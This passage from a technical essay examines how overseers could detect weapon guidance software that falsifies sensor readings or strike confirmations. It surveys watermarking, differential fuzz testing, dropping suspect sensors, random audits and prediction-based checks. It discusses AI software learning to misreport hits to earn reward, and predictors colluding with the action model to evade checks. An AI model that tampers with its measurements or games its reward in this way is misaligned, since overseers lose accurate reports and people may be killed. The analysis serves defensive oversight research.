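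Mo and Sinopoli's solution, now called physical watermarking, adds a small, secret, random disturbance to the commands. Current readings show the system's response to the current disturbance, while recorded readings show its response to an old one. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars*, explain the test with a simple system:

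next reading = a × current reading + b × (normal command + disturbance) + noise

The operators know everything on the right except the noise, so they can subtract the rest. Suppose b is 1, and the noise and the disturbance both have a variance of 1. With genuine readings, only the noise remains after the subtraction, so the variance is 1. In a replay, the readings still contain the old disturbance, and the operators also subtract a new one that was never in them. The noise and the two disturbances together give a variance of 3.

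If all three follow bell curves, an alarm with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would detect the replay 65 percent of the time after 10 readings and 90 percent after 20. With a disturbance half as large, those figures fall to 12 and 20 percent. The JASSM's seeker supplies only 10 to 15 good pictures, so a test based on them would need a large disturbance.

A large disturbance makes the system harder to control. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) give up some control performance to improve detection. According to *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of these methods by Liu, Mo and Johansson, the disturbance raises both the control cost, a combined measure of error and effort, and the average alarm statistic in proportion to its variance. Halving the disturbance's size therefore cuts both increases to a quarter. In one simulation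 of linked water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues used a watermark that raised the control cost by 30 percent. For a missile, part of that increase could be a less accurate hit.

Watermarking can constrain a corrupted majority of sensors, but its guarantee applies only to a long-run average. Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that, under certain conditions, sensors can stay undetected only if the average power of the distortion they add is zero, even if every sensor is malicious and they all cooperate. A brief false report at the end of a flight would hardly change that average.

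The proof also requires that honest equipment carries out the commands and keeps the disturbance secret. In a weapon, the suspect software does the steering, so it would have access to any disturbance that passed through it. Separate hardware would have to add the disturbance between the guidance software and the control fins. Even if the disturbance stays secret, watermarking misses attacks in which the errors in the readings don't depend on the operators' commands, as Weerakkody and colleagues note.

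### Watermarks that a camera can see

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) applies watermarking to camera images, while most watermarking research uses simple numerical readings. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm must reach a target without hitting a person's moving arm. One neural network reduces each image to a short list of numbers, and another predicts how those numbers will change after each disturbed command. The detector adds up the differences between the predictions and the images it receives. If the evidence of a replay persists, a supervisor switches to a simple controller that ignores the camera and stops the robot.

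This is one of the closest published designs to a test for a seeker, but it assumes that the attacker can't see the disturbance and that the robot's readings of its own position and speed are trustworthy. A missile would need a different fallback because it can't stop in midair.

An outside observer may be able to run the check without relying on a weapon's internal records. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) and *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel* (2026) both note that ordinary watermark tests need access to internal control signals, so they instead hide a pattern in a robot's movements that someone with the right key can detect from a distance. The pattern is meant to prove who owns the control software in the 2025 paper and to send messages in the 2026 paper.

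Ko and colleagues used a similar idea to match radio messages to cars. Each car makes small random changes to its steering or speed and radios the pattern and its own network address to a roadside unit. The unit then looks for the car whose movements match. The method worked in a laboratory and in a field test with two sedans and a traffic radar.

A drone that could see a weapon in flight might use such a test to check that a datalink message came from that weapon. But Ko and colleagues assume that all the cars are honest. The test would also end at impact, so it could not show whether the warhead had damaged the target.

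### Random settings on a radiation detector

Active tests can also take place before a sensor is used. The February 2026 experiment in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* addresses an arms control problem. Once an inspector has sent a radiation detector into the field, no new measurement from it is certain to be free of tampering. The inspector can instead run the same random tests on the field detector and on a trusted "golden copy" kept in a laboratory.

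The researchers used three detectors from two manufacturers, including one detector that dated from 1985 or earlier. They placed the same radioactive source near each detector and recorded 100 measurements of 30 seconds, randomly changing two signal settings and the computer's clock. They then wrote tampering code that acted only on Sundays and duplicated each detected gamma ray with a probability of one half. The code changed a function while the program was running, so inspecting the source code would not have revealed the tampering. A country could use such a trick to remove and keep part of the material it had promised to destroy.

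The random clock settings exposed the Sunday rule. If each day of the week is equally likely, ten random settings would miss Sunday 21 percent of the time, and 30 would miss it 1 percent. Such a test can't find a trigger that depends on something the inspector doesn't vary.

The tampering was clearly visible in every pair of detectors shown, but only by eye. Normal differences between detectors gave comparison statistics of about 3 to 15, whereas a simple theory predicts about 1. The values also followed a curve as one setting changed, so a single alarm level would not have worked. Comparing a detector with its own earlier record gave about 0.6 without tampering, probably because of how the researchers processed the data. An unusually low value therefore does not prove that one record is a copy of another.

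Three detectors and one kind of tampering are too few to estimate how often the method would miss tampering or raise false alarms.

A military could test a seeker from its stocks against a trusted copy, using the same scenes and random settings for both. This might reveal that someone had altered one unit. But if both units ran the same software, the test would not reveal a tendency to misreport that came from training, because both would misreport in the same way. To reveal that tendency, the trusted copy would need software that had never learned from a score for confirmed hits.

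### Dropping the suspect sensors

After an alarm, an overseer still has to decide which channels to believe. Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, simulated a cart that balances a pole with the help of a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor. Their method works in four steps:

1. An ordinary detector raises alerts about the cart's position and speed and about the pole's angle and rotation.
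2. The method uses these alerts, and a map of which sensors contribute to which quantity, to update the probability that each sensor is under attack.
3. If it is unsure about a sensor, it pushes the cart in the way that best separates the competing explanations.
4. It stops using sensors that are probably compromised and recalculates its recent estimates without them.

Andersson and Dán ran 50 simulations of each attack. The pole fell much less often with their method than with any of the alternatives. In the longer attacks, the alternatives failed every time. The pushes helped most when the attacker altered several sensors. After one attack on the wheel sensor ended, a version without pushes kept flagging that sensor as suspect for longer than the full method did.

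In one scenario, two of the three sensors gave false readings at the same time for two seconds. The method could cope with this partly because it had a model of how the cart moves and had already received three seconds of untampered readings. A weapon whose software tampered with its readings from launch would provide no such period.

Andersson and Dán also assume that the attacker can't change the commands or the code, and that attacks on different sensors are independent. Neither assumption suits a weapon whose software is under suspicion. Suppose each channel has a 1 percent chance of being false, and the weapon's two channels, the seeker's estimate and the hit report, agree with each other but contradict the overhead image. If the channels fail independently, the chance that only the image is false is about 1 in 100, and the chance that both weapon channels are false is about 1 in 10,000.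 The method would assign a 99 percent probability to the image being wrong and would discard it.

If the same software writes both weapon channels, a single fault can falsify both. If that fault has a 1 percent chance of occurring, a false image and false weapon channels are equally likely explanations for a mismatch, so the overseer has no reason to discard the image.

Dropping channels also makes the remaining estimate less precise, even when the method is right to drop them. If only one channel is left, there is nothing to check it against.

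### Random audits

These comparisons don't help much if every channel reports the same false result. A random audit checks some strikes even when the channels agree, by sending an inspector or ordering a later image. The selection must stay secret until the weapon has reported, so that the software can't adjust its report based on whether the strike will be audited.

Audits are better at estimating how common tampering is than at finding each case. In the earlier invented example, 10 of 10,000 confirmations involved tampering. Auditing 5 percent of all confirmations would take 500 audits, or 17 a day at the pace of the Iran campaign. The audits would have only a 40 percent chance of including any of the 10 tampered ones. If all 500 found nothing wrong, the military could be 95 percent confident that the tampering rate was below about 0.6 percent, which would still allow up to about 60 cases.

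Audits can also make false reports unprofitable. Suppose a false report earns one point if nobody audits it and loses P points if someone does. With an audit rate of c, false reports lose points on average if:

P > (1 − c) ÷ c

At a 5 percent audit rate, the penalty must exceed 19 points, and at 1 percent it must exceed 99. If nobody can audit a certain kind of target, no penalty is large enough. But a large penalty also means that an auditor who wrongly rejects real hits would teach the software to avoid the targets where this happens.

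Anand and Pappas found that the rate of checking also changes which false reports do the most damage. Below a critical rate, the team of robots is harmed most by a few very large lies about the cells that other robots are least likely to check. Above that rate, many small errors that resemble ordinary noise do the most harm. More frequent checking therefore makes large lies less attractive without removing the reward for small exaggerations.

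Anand and Pappas also show that reports made late in the survey receive fewer checks because less time and budget remain. They therefore set a deadline for new reports and leave the final rounds for checking. A military could similarly keep some satellite passes and inspection teams for after the last strike. It should also set a minimum audit rate for each kind of target.

The main objection is that inspectors often can't reach the target, and a delayed image may show repairs instead of damage.

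### After a strike: correcting the record and the reward

When a check exposes a false confirmation, commanders can put a working radar back on the target list. Developers can also remove the undeserved reward so it no longer trains the software to misreport. Roger and colleagues had this use in mind for most of their work. They accept that some tampering will occur, provided the detectors learn from it and training can eventually reduce it to zero.

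This approach works only if corrections arrive before the software has learned too much from false rewards. If confirmation took two weeks, a campaign at the pace of the one in Iran would carry out about 4,760 strikes before the first result arrived. Developers who had already trained the software on the early reports would have to undo that training, for example by returning to an earlier version.

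Roger and colleagues suggest that filtering out a fixed share of the most suspicious cases may be enough. For weapons, developers could leave doubtful strikes out of the training data instead of deciding whether each one was false. The software would then get no reward for hits that are hard to confirm, so it could learn to prefer targets that are easy to film, as the Ukrainian crews do.

A correction made after a strike can prevent a second attack on the wrong building, but it can't bring back the people killed in the first.

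### Before a strike: checking a prediction

An overseer who wants to prevent harm has to act before the final measurements exist. Roger and colleagues propose using an AI system's predictions of those measurements instead. Their detectors examine the model that makes the predictions, so they don't need the real results. Before a strike, a detector would look for signs that the predicted success was false, and the overseer would then decide whether to allow the attack.

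Developers can compare the model's past predictions with what the sensors later recorded and keep training it to be accurate. Roger and colleagues therefore expect its predictions to be its best guess on average. A second model could predict what the overseer would decide, which would make it practical to check every proposed attack.

A check with good average accuracy can still fail in rare cases, and these could coincide with the worst proposals. Suppose the weapon's software proposes a seriously wrong attack once in 1,000 times, and the check misses 5 percent of wrong attacks. If the failures are unrelated, a wrong attack gets through once in 20,000 proposals. If the check always fails on the same cases as the software, a wrong attack gets through once in 1,000 proposals, so the check adds no protection.

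Both could fail together if they learned from the same incorrect data, or if the predictor and the system that chooses actions cooperate. Roger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say it is unclear whether countermeasures would work.

Roger and colleagues suggest turning the model that chooses the actions into the model that predicts the measurements, which could make shared failures more likely. The predictor would start with whatever information the weapon's software has about its plan, but it could also have the same blind spots. A separately trained predictor would be more independent but might lack information about the flaw. They also suggest combining several detectors, some built on other models. This would help only if the detectors fail on different cases, and the detectors in the "quirky" model experiments often failed on the same tasks.

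The prediction must also depend on the fact being checked. To reveal the mistake at Minab, a model would have had to predict something that depended on who used the building, such as what a person at the gate would see.

Time is less of a problem before launch, when people review a target a day or two ahead. In flight, an overseer can add real measurements, such as the seeker's first pictures, but the JASSM gets good pictures for only two or three seconds. No person could review them in that time, so software would have to decide whether to call off the attack. It would also need a way to steer the missile to a safe place without relying on guidance software that may have been tampered with.
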